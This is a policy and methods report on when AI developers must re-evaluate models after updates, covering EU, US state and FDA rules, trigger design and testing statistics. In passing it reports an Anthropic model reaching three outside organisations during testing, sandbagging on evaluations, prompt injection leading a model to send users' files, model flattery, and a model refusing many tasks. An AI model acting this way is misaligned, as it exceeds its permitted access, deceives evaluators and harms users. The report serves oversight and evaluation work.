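It is harder to say whether the law requires a new assessment when a model gains the ability to draw legible text in images. The Code counts the ability to process images as a possible source of systemic risk, but fraud is not among the four compulsory risks, which include harmful manipulation and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Developers must also look for other risks, and the Code's examples include threats to economic security and false content. However, a risk counts as systemic only if it is specific to the capabilities of the most advanced models, has a significant impact on the EU market and can spread at scale. A developer could reasonably argue that fake receipts fail the first condition, since less advanced models can also draw text.

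The same upgrade could require a full assessment under the Code if the developer relies on text filters to keep biological weapons information from users. An infographic that passes those filters weakens a safeguard against one of the compulsory risks, so the justification for release may no longer hold. The change in how the model handles receipts might not require an assessment on its own.

Edited photographs of real people fall partly under other rules. The Code includes sexual images of children and of non-consenting adults among the risks to consider. Since 2 December 2026, an amendment to the AI Act has banned AI systems that generate such material, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026). The Commission had already opened an investigation into X over Grok in January under the Digital Services Act. The ban sets no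 schedule for new tests, but a developer that changes its image editor must test it again to know whether it still complies.

Whether a longer context window triggers a new assessment depends on measurements. The Code does not name context length, but it does name inference compute, which increases when a model processes more text. A window that the model can't use well may add little ability. But the Code's description of harmful manipulation specifically mentions conversations with many turns and personalised targeting, and both could become more effective when a model remembers more about a user. The Code also includes public mental health among its examples of possible risks. It is sensible to treat a larger window as a trigger point for light evaluations, including tests of the safeguards at the new length, and to carry out a full assessment if abilities or refusals change materially.

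An incident could trigger a new assessment. A developer must send an initial report within 10 days of learning that its model was involved in a death, or within 15 days for serious harm to physical or mental health. A single death linked to a long conversation can therefore give the developer grounds for updating its Model Report, whereas OpenAI's own frameworks use a scale of dozens or thousands of deaths.

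### When someone else modifies the model

The Code mainly concerns the original developer. The Commission's guidelines of July 2025 treat all of that company's later training as part of the same model's life, so an update does not normally count as a new model. A different company that modifies the model can become the provider of a new one and take on the duties itself. The guidelines decide this by training compute:

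modification compute > ⅓ × original training compute

If the original model took 6 × 10²⁵ operations to train, a company becomes a provider by fine-tuning it with more than 2 × 10²⁵ operations. If the company can't find out or estimate the original figure for a model with systemic risk, the cutoff is a third of the Act's 10²⁵ threshold, or about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations.

The test is easy to apply and spares thousands of small companies from duties designed for the largest developers. But it is a poor measure of added danger, because the large gains that Davidson and colleagues surveyed typically needed less than 1% of the original training compute. In the example above, 1% is 6 × 10²³ operations, about a thirtieth of the amount that would make the company a provider.

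The compute test doesn't count changes outside the weights. Giving a model a scaffold, a browser or a database of undisclosed software flaws involves no training, so the modification compute is zero however much more the model can do. The group that built an espionage system around Claude Code would not have become a provider under this test. The original developer remains responsible for the model, but it has to find out about the scaffold first. The Code suggests that developers watch software repositories, public forums and social media, collect feedback from users and pay bounties for reported faults.

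### EU enforcement since August 2026

The European Commission gained the power to enforce these duties on 2 August 2026. It can demand information, evaluate models itself, require developers to reduce risks, and restrict or recall models. Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026) puts the maximum fine at €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The Commission says in *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations* that it prefers technical discussions with developers and treats formal powers as a fallback.

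The AI Office turned to the formal powers within weeks. It sent its first requests for information on 24 August, with additional questions for developers of models with systemic risk, according to Mätzler in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. On 11 September, Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier told journalists that in extreme cases the Commission could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models", as Cornelißen (2026) reports in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*.

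The first serious cases concern the break-in at Hugging Face and a similar incident in which an Anthropic model gained access to three outside organisations during testing. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) describes a Euronews report that both companies gave the AI Office documents voluntarily, but that the office judged them insufficient and sent formal requests. In November the Commission asked for more information. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) lists its questions, including how many incidents occurred and how the companies had since changed their risk assessments. With the last question, the Commission came close to asking whether the incidents led to the kind of update that Measure 7.6 describes.

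*EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) cites a Bloomberg report that by early December the Commission was preparing formal investigations of both companies, which could open that month or in January. Officially, the Commission was still assessing their replies. The cases may depend on whether the Act applies at all, because it exempts research and both incidents happened during tests. People familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that the incidents could still count as a failure of risk assessment. Even a clear ruling on whether the Act applies would not settle how large a change to a released product must be to count as "material".

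Outsiders can't easily check developers' answers to that question. Developers have to publish summaries of their Model Reports only when necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk, which CSET considers a significant limit on public scrutiny. In an open letter, also described by Uuk, The Future Society and other nonprofits point out that the most demanding duties depend on what developers declare about themselves. They ask the EU to build the capacity to verify evaluation results and other claims.

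### California, New York and Illinois

The American state laws require more public disclosure and less testing than the EU's rules. The California Legislature's *SB 53* (2025) covers "frontier models", defined as those trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, ten times the EU's threshold. The count includes later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, so a model first trained with 9.5 × 10²⁵ operations would cross the threshold if fine-tuning added another 6 × 10²⁴.

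A developer must publish a transparency report before or when it deploys a new frontier model or a "substantially modified version" of an existing one. The report gives the release date, intended uses, restrictions, supported languages and forms of output, such as text or images. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must also summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk, the results, and the extent to which outside evaluators were involved. A system card can serve as the report.

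The law leaves "substantially modified" undefined and requires each large developer to publish a framework explaining how it decides when a modification is substantial enough to require a new report. The developer must also comply with its framework, so breaking its own rule violates the law. This makes a precise rule enforceable, but it may also encourage developers to write vague rules, which are harder to break. A developer can loosen its rule later if it publishes the change and its reasons within 30 days.

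It is unclear whether giving a model a new tool counts as a modification. California defines an AI model as an "engineered or machine-based system", which seems broad enough to include the software around the weights, but it defines a frontier model by the amount of computation used to train it, so a developer could read the law as covering only retrained models. Adding speech or image output is more likely to require a new report, because the old report's list of output types would be wrong.

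California's definition of catastrophic risk excludes most of the harms that narrow gains have caused so far. A single incident must cause more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, and the model must do one of three things: give expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, carry out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escape its developer's or user's control. None of the three covers a person using a model to forge receipts.

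The law also contains a version of the marginal risk argument. It disregards information that is publicly available in substantially similar form "from a source other than a foundation model". A developer can therefore cite a textbook as an existing source, but not a rival's chatbot. This prevents developers from excusing a dangerous ability by saying that their rivals already offer it.

New York and Illinois largely follow California. New York's RAISE Act requires a transparency report for the same two events (Davis Wright Tremaine, *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers*, 2026). The act does not treat companies that only build applications on someone else's model as frontier developers, so it leaves the same gap for outside scaffolds as the EU's compute test. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315)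 repeats California's phrase "substantially modified" without defining it.

| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force from | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027, with framework and audit duties from January 2028 |
| What calls for a report | A new or substantially modified frontier model | The same | The same |
| When the report is due | Before or at deployment | The same | The same |
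| Time to report a critical safety incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Independent audit | None | None | Every year from 2028 |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |

Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* gives the New York and California penalties, and Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* gives those for Illinois. For a company with billions in revenue, these penalties are small compared with the EU's 3% of turnover.

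Illinois adds the most useful check. From 2028, a large developer must hire an auditor with no financial interest in the company to examine whether it has substantially complied with the law's framework and reporting duties. The auditor sees unredacted documents, and the developer publishes a summary and a redacted report within 30 days. An auditor could take a list of the year's updates, apply the developer's rule for substantial modifications to each, and check whether a report followed each update that qualified. That will work only if the developer keeps such a list and its rule is specific enough to apply.

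All three laws require developers to summarise the assessments that their frameworks call for, but none requires new tests after every substantial modification. If a framework calls for no new tests after an update, the developer can publish a report without running any. The EU Code has stricter testing requirements, but under it developers share most of the results only with the AI Office.

### Pre-approved changes to medical AI

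American regulators have dealt with a similar problem in medical devices. A company that sells software for reading X-rays may want to retrain it regularly, but a change that could significantly affect a device's safety or effectiveness normally requires a new submission to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). Since December 2022, a company has been able to ask the FDA to approve a "predetermined change control plan" along with the device. Once the plan is approved, the company can release later changes that follow it without a new submission.

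The FDA's guidance for AI devices, finalised in December 2024, recommends that a plan have three parts. The company describes the specific changes it intends to make. It sets out how it will collect data, retrain and test the software, and release the update, including what test result counts as a pass. It also assesses the benefits and risks of the changes and explains how it will control those risks.

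For example, a company might plan to retrain pneumonia-detection software on images from new brands of scanner. The plan could require the company to test each update on 2,000 images the software has not seen, and to release the update only if it still detects at least 92% of cases without raising more false alarms. The company could then immediately release an update that reached 94%, but not one that reached 90%. To make the software detect broken ribs as well, the company would need to go back to the FDA.

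The EU has a comparable rule for high-risk AI systems, such as those used in hiring. A change does not count as a substantial modification if the provider planned it and covered it in the original conformity assessment. This exception does not extend to general-purpose models, and the rules for high-risk systems will not apply before December 2027.

The medical approach would be difficult to copy in full. X-ray software has one stated purpose and a measurable error rate, while a general-purpose model has many uses, and people keep finding new ones. No plan could have listed every use for legible text, for example. But developers make some changes repeatedly, such as raising a token budget, retraining on recent data or connecting another tool of a familiar kind. They could agree in advance on the tests and pass marks for those changes, and reserve full assessments for changes outside the plan.

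Signatories of the EU Code already produce much of the material for such a plan. In their Model Reports, they must describe how they intend to develop the model over the next six months and name the foreseeable conditions that would invalidate the case for release. The main difference is that the FDA reviews the tests and pass marks before the company makes the change, while the AI Office receives the developer's framework and reports but doesn't have to approve them.

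## Choosing triggers and setting their thresholds

Developers' frameworks and the law mostly leave developers to define their own triggers. A developer has to decide what to watch, how large a change should trigger re-evaluation, and how sure it must be that the change is real.

### What each kind of trigger catches, misses and costs

| Trigger | Catches | Misses | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elapsed time | Changes from any source, including ones nobody logged | Whatever happens between two dates, until the next one | Predictable, but wasted if nothing has changed |
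| Training compute | Broad gains from large training runs | New tools, better scaffolds and cheap training in one skill | Almost nothing, because the developer already records it |
| General capability score | Broad gains from any source | A gain in one skill, and changes in behaviour | Days of mostly automated testing |
| Test of one skill | A gain at a known bottleneck | Any skill not on the list | Days or weeks, plus experts to build the test |
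| New affordance | New tools and access, before users get them | Outsiders' scaffolds, and old abilities found late | Little to detect, but frequent changes mean frequent tests |
| Incident or outside discovery | Problems that nobody thought to test for | Problems that nobody has found or reported | Little to monitor, but the harm may already have happened |

The testing times come from *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025), a report by the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of leading developers. Comparing a model with an earlier one on automated benchmarks takes days. Testing whether a model removes a particular bottleneck takes from a few days to a couple of weeks, or longer if the first results are worrying. The Forum doubts that simulating a whole attack with human participants is feasible for every model, because it is so expensive.

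The effort a time trigger requires depends on how much delay the developer will accept. If a dangerous gain is equally likely to arrive on any day, it will go unexamined for an average of three months when reviews happen every six months. Light monthly evaluations reduce that to about two weeks but will miss more.

An affordance trigger doesn't depend on a test result, because a new tool goes through the developer's own release process. The Forum recommends separate assessments for qualitatively new abilities, such as using a computer, even if the model scores lower on traditional benchmarks. It also suggests that a longer context window may need no extra tests if it adds little to what an attacker can do. That is reasonable for dangerous capabilities, the report's subject, but long inputs can still weaken filters.

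An incident can change a developer's view of a model's risk even if the model's test scores haven't changed. In the system card for Fable 5.1, Anthropic raised its assessment of catastrophic misalignment risk from "very low" to "low". It attributed the change to greater uncertainty after disclosures about how models had behaved during cybersecurity tests.

### Abraham and Bucknall's three-part system

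Abraham and Bucknall want to replace vague terms such as "material change" with three types of trigger, each with its own consequence:

- A capability trigger leads to a full re-evaluation. It applies when a change moves benchmark results beyond a set threshold, significantly alters refusals on a fixed set of safety tests, or introduces a dangerous capability that was previously absent.
- A drift trigger leads to updated documentation. It applies when a model's answers to a large, fixed set of prompts shift by more than a set amount.
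- A component trigger leads to disclosure within a fixed period. It applies when the developer changes a part of the system around the weights, such as a filter or a tool.

They describe the thresholds as illustrative and give no figures. They also leave open the value judgements of which behaviours matter and how much drift is too much.

The system covers changes outside the weights without requiring a full re-evaluation after each one, but the capability trigger works only if someone has already decided to run the tests. If a developer connects a model to laboratory equipment, for example, the component trigger requires only disclosure. To fix this, certain component changes, such as new tools and relaxed filters, could also require a light evaluation to show whether the capability trigger applies.

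Drift that could harm people should also lead to a test of the changed behaviour, as well as new documentation. OpenAI had to withdraw a GPT-4o update that made the model flatter users, even though the change might have counted only as drift.

### Whether one general score is enough

A developer can skip most tests of individual skills if a model's skills improve together, because a general score will then rise whenever a dangerous skill improves. But if skills improve unevenly, a dangerous one can improve while the general score hardly changes.

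There is good evidence that skills rise together across models. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, described 179 models with one number each and used it to predict their scores on 38 benchmarks:

score = σ(α × (C − D))

C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, α is how steeply scores rise with capability, and σ is an S-shaped curve that keeps the result between 0 and 1. On benchmarks with more than 40 results, the predictions accounted for 81% of the variation in scores on average. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) found that a single factor explained 75% of the variance across 156 models and ten benchmarks.

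Some of this agreement comes from comparing old models with new ones. The research organisation Epoch AI reports a median rank correlation of 0.73 between benchmarks, but points out that models released years apart will rank the same way on almost any test. *One Capability or Many?* (Zhu, 2026) tried to separate the effect of release date from other sources of agreement, using 96 model configurations and twelve benchmarks. One factor accounted for 74.5% of the variance that the benchmarks shared, and about half of the variation in that factor was associated with release date. Removing the date trend lowered the factor's share to 59.6%, but the estimate was uncertain enough that the true drop could be zero.

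Zhu then predicted each model's results on four benchmarks of paid professional work from its other scores. A single average explained 77% of the variation, and three factors explained 81%. This small improvement was statistically clear with the best-fitting methods but reversed with a different family of methods. Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, reports a much larger change, with the main factor's share falling from 92% to 64% once reasoning models arrived. The 64% figure is weak evidence because it rests on only four models.

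The reason skills rise together matters more here than the exact percentage. Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* offers two explanations. One deep ability may underlie all the scores, or developers may work on many unrelated skills at once because customers want them all. The article also finds a weaker pattern, in which Claude models do well at agent tasks and less well at vision and mathematics, and treats it as slight evidence for the second explanation. If that explanation is right, the correlation will fail exactly when a developer updates a deployed model to improve one skill.

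Studies of successive versions show such uneven changes:

- *AutoLab* (2026) compared four pairs of old and new models on research and engineering tasks. MiMo v2.5 Pro improved overall but got worse at programming graphics chips. Qwen 3.6 Plus stayed strong at developing models, while its scores in three other categories fell to zero or nearly zero.
- Amin (2026), in *The Growing Pains of Frontier Models*, found a correlation of 0.72 between coding and science scores across 34 models. The slope of the relationship was 1.15 for Google's models and 0.23 for DeepSeek's, so a rise in one skill implied very different changes in the other.
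- *Does Capability Transfer to Subjective Behavior -- and Would Our Instruments Tell Us?* (2026) scored models on nine aspects of emotional support. GPT-5's score for holding back from giving advice fell by 2.44 points, while its average fell by only 0.32.

Averaging makes such changes hard to see. In an index of twelve equally weighted benchmarks, a 40-point gain on one raises the average by only 3.3 points. The index may also leave out the skill. Zhu excluded the only benchmark involving images from the main analysis because too few models had results, so an improvement in drawing legible text would not have affected the score.

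General capability scores are an even poorer guide to behaviour. *PropensityBench* (2025) found that general capability was largely unrelated to how readily models chose unsafe actions. General knowledge can also be a poor indicator of dangerous knowledge within a field. *FUSE* (2026), a set of tests on biological and chemical hazards, warns that general scientific proficiency overstates what models know about carrying out harmful work.

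Developers nevertheless use overall comparisons when they release models. Anthropic noted in July 2026 that Claude Opus 5 was not more capable overall than Fable 5, which it had already assessed. It also judged that Claude Sonnet 5 did not advance the company's capability frontier, and tested that model's risks in several separate areas. An overall comparison is a sensible first filter, but it can miss a narrow gain, as can the EU Code's comparison with a safe reference model.

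A general capability score can still help detect a narrow gain if the developer compares a model's benchmark results with those its general score predicts. Epoch AI publishes curves showing the score to expect on each benchmark at a given level of general capability. If a model's general score predicts 30% on a hacking test and the model scores 55%, the developer has reason to investigate. Ho and colleagues found that Claude models beat their predicted scores on a coding benchmark.

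Another option is a separate index for each dangerous field. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) used an index of about fifteen cybersecurity benchmarks to estimate that Mythos Preview was roughly seven months ahead of the trend, with a plausible range of three to 13 months. Even this index combined skills that had changed by different amounts. There was strong evidence of a jump in the model's ability to write exploits, but it was unclear how much better it had become at finding flaws on a fixed budget.

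A threshold for a general score is also hard to interpret. Lewis (2026) argues in *General capability* that no scale of AI capability has units of constant size the way the Celsius scale does. A rule such as "re-test after a five-point rise" may therefore require a large improvement at one level and a trivial one at another. A threshold for a specific skill is easier to justify because the developer can connect it to a step in a route to harm.

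### How many trials a threshold needs

Suppose a model completes a dangerous task in 5% of attempts, and the developer wants to know if an update raises this to 10%. A few dozen attempts are too few to tell, because the number of successes varies by chance. The developer has to choose acceptable rates of false alarms and missed rises. A test at the 5% significance level gives a false alarm one time in twenty when nothing has changed, and with 80% power it detects a real rise to 10% four times in five.

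With old and new success rates p₁ and p₂, and their average p̄, the number of independent trials needed for each version is approximately:

n = [1.96 × √(2p̄(1 − p̄)) + 0.84 × √(p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂))]² / (p₂ − p₁)²

The number 1.96 corresponds to the 5% level and 0.84 to 80% power.

| Old success rate | New success rate | Trials per version |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 2% | about 2,320 |
| 5% | 10% | about 435 |
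| 5% | 20% | about 76 |
| 50% | 55% | about 1,565 |

Detecting a rise in the success rate at a bottleneck from 50% to 55% takes more than three times as many trials as detecting a rise from 5% to 10%. But it makes a route to harm only 1.1 times as likely to succeed, instead of twice as likely. It makes sense to set the threshold for a bottleneck as a ratio, such as a doubling, instead of a number of percentage points. The developer can then spend its trials on steps that often fail.

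435 trials cost $4,350 per version at AISI's average of $10 for a run on its hacking exercises. The trials must be independent, however, and repeated attempts at one task usually are not. If m attempts at the same task have a correlation of ρ, they give as much information as m / (1 + (m − 1)ρ) independent ones. With six attempts at each of 71 tasks and a correlation of 0.5, the 426 attempts give only as much information as about 122 independent ones. Adding new tasks therefore helps more than adding attempts at the same tasks. Running both versions on the same tasks and comparing them task by task also helps, because it removes much of the variation caused by differences in task difficulty.

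Small samples have already produced false alarms. An early draft of *Does Capability Transfer to Subjective Behavior* reported that Claude Opus 4.7 had become worse than Opus 4.6 at holding back advice, but the two models had only four test scenarios in common. With 30 shared scenarios, the comparison showed an improvement instead. Published scores often lack the statistics needed to spot such errors. Zhu cites a review of 445 benchmarks in which only 16% reported uncertainty estimates or statistical tests when comparing models.

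### False alarms when testing many skills

A developer that tests many skills will see some of them "improve" by chance. With 40 independent tests at the 5% level, the chance of at least one false alarm when nothing has changed is:

1 − 0.95⁴⁰ ≈ 87%

On average there will be two false alarms. If each led to a full assessment, the developer would waste a lot of work, and staff might start to ignore the alarms.

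The simplest remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the 5% by the number of tests. Each skill is then tested at the 0.125% level, and the chance of any false alarm falls to about 5%. But with the same 435 trials per skill, the chance of detecting a real rise from 5% to 10% in one skill drops from 80% to about 33%. Restoring it to 80% takes about 920 trials.

Retesting only the flagged skills is usually a better use of the money. If the second test also uses the 5% level, each unchanged skill has a 0.25% chance of being flagged both times.

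| Method for 40 skills | Chance of any false alarm | Chance of detecting one real doubling | Total trials per version |
|---|---|---|---|
| 435 trials each, no correction | 87% | 80% | 17,400 |
| 435 trials each, Bonferroni correction | 5% | 33% | 17,400 |
| 920 trials each, Bonferroni correction | 5% | 80% | 36,800 |
| 435 trials each, then 870 new trials after each alarm | under 10% | 78% | about 19,100 on average if nothing has changed |

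The second test has to include new trials of the old version. If the old version scored low by bad luck the first time, comparing the new version with that score again would repeat the mistake. The calculation also assumes that errors are independent across skills. A faulty automatic grader could raise all 40 scores at once, and a second test with the same grader would confirm the false result.

For severe harms, a developer should accept more false alarms to avoid missing a real gain. The Frontier Model Forum reports that developers may deliberately send too many models for further assessment for this reason. It also suggests considering how close a model is to a dangerous level of capability. A modest rise that may be acceptable far below that level deserves a closer look just below it.

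### Measuring drift in behaviour

Drift can be measured with a fixed set of requests and a short list of possible outcomes, such as answering, refusing or passing the case to a person. Abbas, Hassani and Awad (2026), in *RADE*, define drift between two versions as the probability that a request's outcome changes. In practice:

drift = requests whose outcome changed / all requests in the set

Suppose a developer sends 1,000 requests to both versions. The new version answers 60 that the old one refused, and refuses 60 that the old one answered. The refusal rate is unchanged, but drift is 12%. The 60 new answers could include a serious failure, so someone should read them.

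Models also vary between runs. If a model refuses a borderline request half the time, two runs of that request will have different outcomes half the time, even without an update. The developer should therefore run the old version twice, measure how often the outcomes differ, and set the drift threshold above that rate.

The choice of prompt also affects the result. *The Impact of Backbone Evolution on LLM-Based Relevance Assessments* (2026) examined models that judge whether documents answer a search query. After an upgrade from Gemini 2.5 Flash to 3.5, results got worse in 4.8% of cases with one prompt and 11.5% with another. A developer that changes its test prompt along with the model can't tell which one caused the change in results.

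Abbas and colleagues acknowledge that this measure does not detect changes in the content of answers. A chatbot that starts flattering users still counts as "answering". So the developer also has to score the content, for accuracy and for behaviour such as sycophancy. *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates* (2026) calls an item a "negative flip" if an old version got it right and a better-scoring new version gets it wrong. As its title indicates, no universal signal predicts which items will flip, so the safest course is to rerun the important ones.

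### When a test is worth its cost

A simple rule is to run a test when the expected harm it prevents is greater than its cost:

q × d × H > C

Here q is the chance that a change has created a serious problem, d is the chance that the test detects it in time, H is the harm that would otherwise occur before someone noticed, and C is the cost of the test, including delays and false alarms.

In an invented example, a new tool has a 1% chance of causing $5 million of harm. A light evaluation that costs $8,700 and detects the problem 80% of the time would prevent $40,000 of expected harm, so it is worth running. A full assessment costing $400,000 would not be worth running, because even a perfect one would prevent only $50,000 of expected harm.

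An alarm from the light evaluation changes the calculation. If the test gives a false alarm 5% of the time, the chance of a real problem after an alarm is:

(0.01 × 0.8) / (0.01 × 0.8 + 0.99 × 0.05) ≈ 14%

A full assessment that detects the problem 90% of the time would now reduce expected harm by about $626,000, which is more than the assessment costs. This is the main economic argument for starting with a light evaluation.

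The rule is only as reliable as the estimate of H. If H includes only refunds and fines, a product can seem safe because the people it harms are cheap to compensate. Abbas and colleagues argue that H should cover damage to everyone affected, and that the operator should not set the figures alone. They exclude harms with no defensible price, such as severe medical errors, and instead set a maximum acceptable probability for each. Sexualised images of real people belong in this group too.

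A maximum probability also determines how much testing is needed. If a safeguard shows no failures in about 300 independent trials, the developer can be 95% confident that its failure rate on similar requests is below 1%. To be equally confident that the rate is below 0.1%, the developer needs about 3,000 trials without a failure. Abbas and colleagues add that the limit should hold for each affected group, since a low average failure rate can hide a high rate for one group.

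### When the test itself stops working

A test is saturated when models already score close to the maximum. Zhu cites a study that found nearly half of 60 benchmarks were saturated. Epoch AI found that Mythos Preview looked similar to GPT-5.5 on several older cybersecurity tests, but newer tests such as ExploitBench showed a large gap between them. By September, GPT-6 Astra had scored 100% on ExploitBench, so that test also became saturated within months.

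The highest achievable score on a test can be well below 100%, because some tasks are faulty or impossible. Epoch AI assumed that only about 65% of the tasks in ExploitGym were solvable as set. Developers should estimate this limit and add harder tasks before scores reach it. A test on which every model scores zero won't show progress until a model completes a whole task, so giving credit for partial success provides an earlier warning.

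Training to the test can also distort scores. Once a score has consequences, a developer may train on similar questions, deliberately or not, and raise the score without changing the model much elsewhere. This causes a false alarm on a test of dangerous capability, but on a test of refusals it makes the model look safer than it is, which is worse. Abraham and Bucknall suggest rotating the tests or letting qualified outsiders use private ones, and acknowledge that neither will solve the problem completely. A developer can also write new questions of the same kind and difficulty, and treat a much better score on the old ones as a warning that the model has been trained to the test.

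Models also reach correct answers by taking shortcuts. *Right Answer, Wrong Method* (2026) checked solutions to advanced science problems and found that the GPT and Gemini families improved with each version but still took shortcuts 13–37% of the time. Claude Opus 4.8 took more shortcuts than Opus 4.7 and scored lower. Graders therefore need to check a sample of the working as well as the final answers.

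Sometimes a model's score includes work done by another model. According to *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems*, Fable 5 refused about 35% of the tasks in an outside test of long jobs, and the system switched to Claude Opus 4.8 partway through. The switch appeared in a separate log, not in the response. In their results, the evaluators separated the tasks Fable 5 had completed alone from those both models had worked on.

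The hardest case is a model that behaves differently because it is being tested. It may deliberately do badly on a test of dangerous capability, known as sandbagging, or refuse more carefully than it would in ordinary use. A threshold based only on rising scores would miss sandbagging, so developers should also investigate an unexplained fall. The Frontier Model Forum recommends comparing several kinds of test and using versions of the model with fewer refusals and extra training on the skill being tested. If a little extra training produces a sudden jump in scores, the model may have been holding back. To check its ordinary behaviour, developers can mix test requests with realistic work and compare the results with monitoring data from actual use.

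## Running the re-evaluation and showing that it was done

Once a trigger applies, the developer has to test the model, decide what to do, and keep a record that lets someone else check the decision. In a hypothetical case, a company sells a chat model that reads and writes text. It plans to give the model a code sandbox with web access and enlarge its context window from 200,000 tokens to a million, without changing the weights.

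The company originally accepted the model's biology risks because the model was worse than specialists at working out why a laboratory experiment had failed. It accepted the cybersecurity risks because the model could write attack code but not run it, and because a filter blocked 95% of harmful requests in tests.

### Recording the change

Staff start by writing down the whole product before and after the change, including the parts that stay the same.

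| Part of the product | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | Current version | Same version |
| Tools | None | Sandbox that runs programs for up to 30 minutes |
| Network access | None | Any public web address |
| Context window | 200,000 tokens | 1 million tokens |
| Tokens the model may write per task | 50,000 | 2 million |
| Filter | Reads the newest 200,000 tokens | Same filter |

The last row is needed even though nobody has changed the filter, because a safeguard can stop working when something around it changes.

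The record is unreliable if it describes the plan instead of the product. Staff should generate the record from the settings actually in use, then try to do what it says the product can't do. For example, a sandbox that can only read web pages can still leak data, though engineers may believe it can't. A program can put a customer's phone number at the end of a web address and request that page, which delivers the number to whoever runs the site.

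The company must also decide whether to test the two changes separately or together. Separate tests show which change causes a problem, but they can miss a problem that arises only when the changes are combined, as OpenAI's separate tests did before the GPT-4o update that made the model flatter users. Two changes give only four configurations, so the company can run its quick tests on all of them.

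### Listing the routes to harm

The sandbox clearly undermines one of the original reasons for release, because the model can now run the code it writes. The company lists six routes to harm that the two changes might affect:

- An attacker uses the model to break into a computer.
- A web page contains hidden instructions, and the model obeys them, for example by sending the user's files to a stranger. Security specialists call this prompt injection.
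- Someone hides a forbidden request in a very long upload.
- A novice asks for help with a dangerous experiment, and the model looks up what it doesn't know.
- A stalker uploads years of someone's posts.
- A distressed user talks to the model for much longer than before.

If the team already has a test for every route on the list, the list is probably incomplete. The Frontier Model Forum recommends separating the people who assess a model from those who develop it. Someone with no stake in the launch date is more likely to add a route that needs a new test.

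### Deciding which old results still count

The company doesn't have to repeat every test. Its results on bias in short conversations without tools still apply to such conversations. The filter's 95% figure may not hold for longer requests, because it was measured on short ones.

*When Benchmark Inferences Do Not Compose* (Reynolds, 2026) explains why two sound results may not together support a sound conclusion. For example, a test of a model and a study of a product may both concern "legal research" but involve different systems and users. Sellers of legal research tools advertised that the way they had built the tools kept answers free of invented material, but a later evaluation found such material in the answers to more than 17% of queries. Reynolds recommends that evaluators check that the system, users, conditions, outcome and period still match before relying on an old result.

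OpenAI's system cards for incremental updates rely heavily on earlier ones. *Update to GPT‑5 System Card* (2025), which covers GPT-5.2, describes the safety approach as largely the same as for GPT-5 and GPT-5.1, so a reader needs those cards too. *Addendum to GPT‑5.2 System Card* (2025), published a week later, covers a coding version that performs better on long jobs and has significantly stronger cybersecurity skills. The addendum lists the agent's sandbox and configurable network access among the safeguards. A sandbox's settings determine whether it mostly adds danger or mostly contains it, so testers need to record them.

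OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026) gives more detail on what the company re-ran. OpenAI compared the model mainly with GPT-5.2 Thinking on forbidden content, attempts to get around refusals, image inputs, health advice, bias and accidental deletion of data. Most results were level or better, but scores fell slightly on the harder health questions, from 42.0% to 40.1%, and on resistance to prompt injection through function calls. OpenAI tested against the latest versions of its older models instead of reusing the scores it had published at their launch, which is good practice because those models may also have changed.

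OpenAI carried over both the model's High rating in biology and chemistry and the safeguards described in the GPT-5 card. Carrying over a High rating is cautious because it keeps the stricter protections in place, but carrying over a safeguard is riskier if users can now reach the model in new ways.

The card also describes a pilot in which OpenAI took past conversations with GPT-5.2 Thinking, removed identifying details, and had GPT-5.4 Thinking write a new final reply to each. An automatic grader then checked the replies for violations. From this, OpenAI estimated that 99.9534% of the new model's replies would comply with its harassment policy even without other safeguards, or about one violation in 2,100 replies. The method shows how an update behaves in ordinary use, but it can't test a feature that no past user had, such as the invented company's sandbox.

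### Light evaluations with safeguards off

The company tests what the model can do before it tests the filter. It uses a version of the model that rarely refuses, gives it the full new token budget, and runs the old and new configurations on the same prompts. The Frontier Model Forum also suggests asking each question in several ways, so that a result doesn't depend on one phrasing.

| Test | Old | New | Threshold set in advance | Alarm |
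|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hacking tasks completed | 18 of 300 (6%) | 63 of 300 (21%) | Twice the old rate | Yes |
| Questions on failed laboratory experiments | 82 of 200 (41%) | 116 of 200 (58%) | 50% | Yes |
| Volunteers' neighbourhoods identified from posts | 9 of 40 | 13 of 40 | Twice the old rate | No |

The biology alarm turns out to be false. When staff read the model's working, they find that for 55 of its 116 correct answers it had found a web page containing the question and its answer. The company writes 400 new questions and gives them to both configurations. The old one scores 41% and the new one scores 43% (95% confidence interval about 38% to 48%), so the new score is below the threshold.

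The company should discount only the copied answers. If the model had found a laboratory manual and used it to solve a problem, that would have been a genuine gain, because it could do the same for a user.

The hacking alarm is real, because the tasks were private and the transcripts show the model running its code, reading the error messages and fixing its mistakes. The result for the stalker route is inconclusive, because 40 volunteers are too few to rule out a doubling. The company should record it as unresolved and recruit more volunteers.

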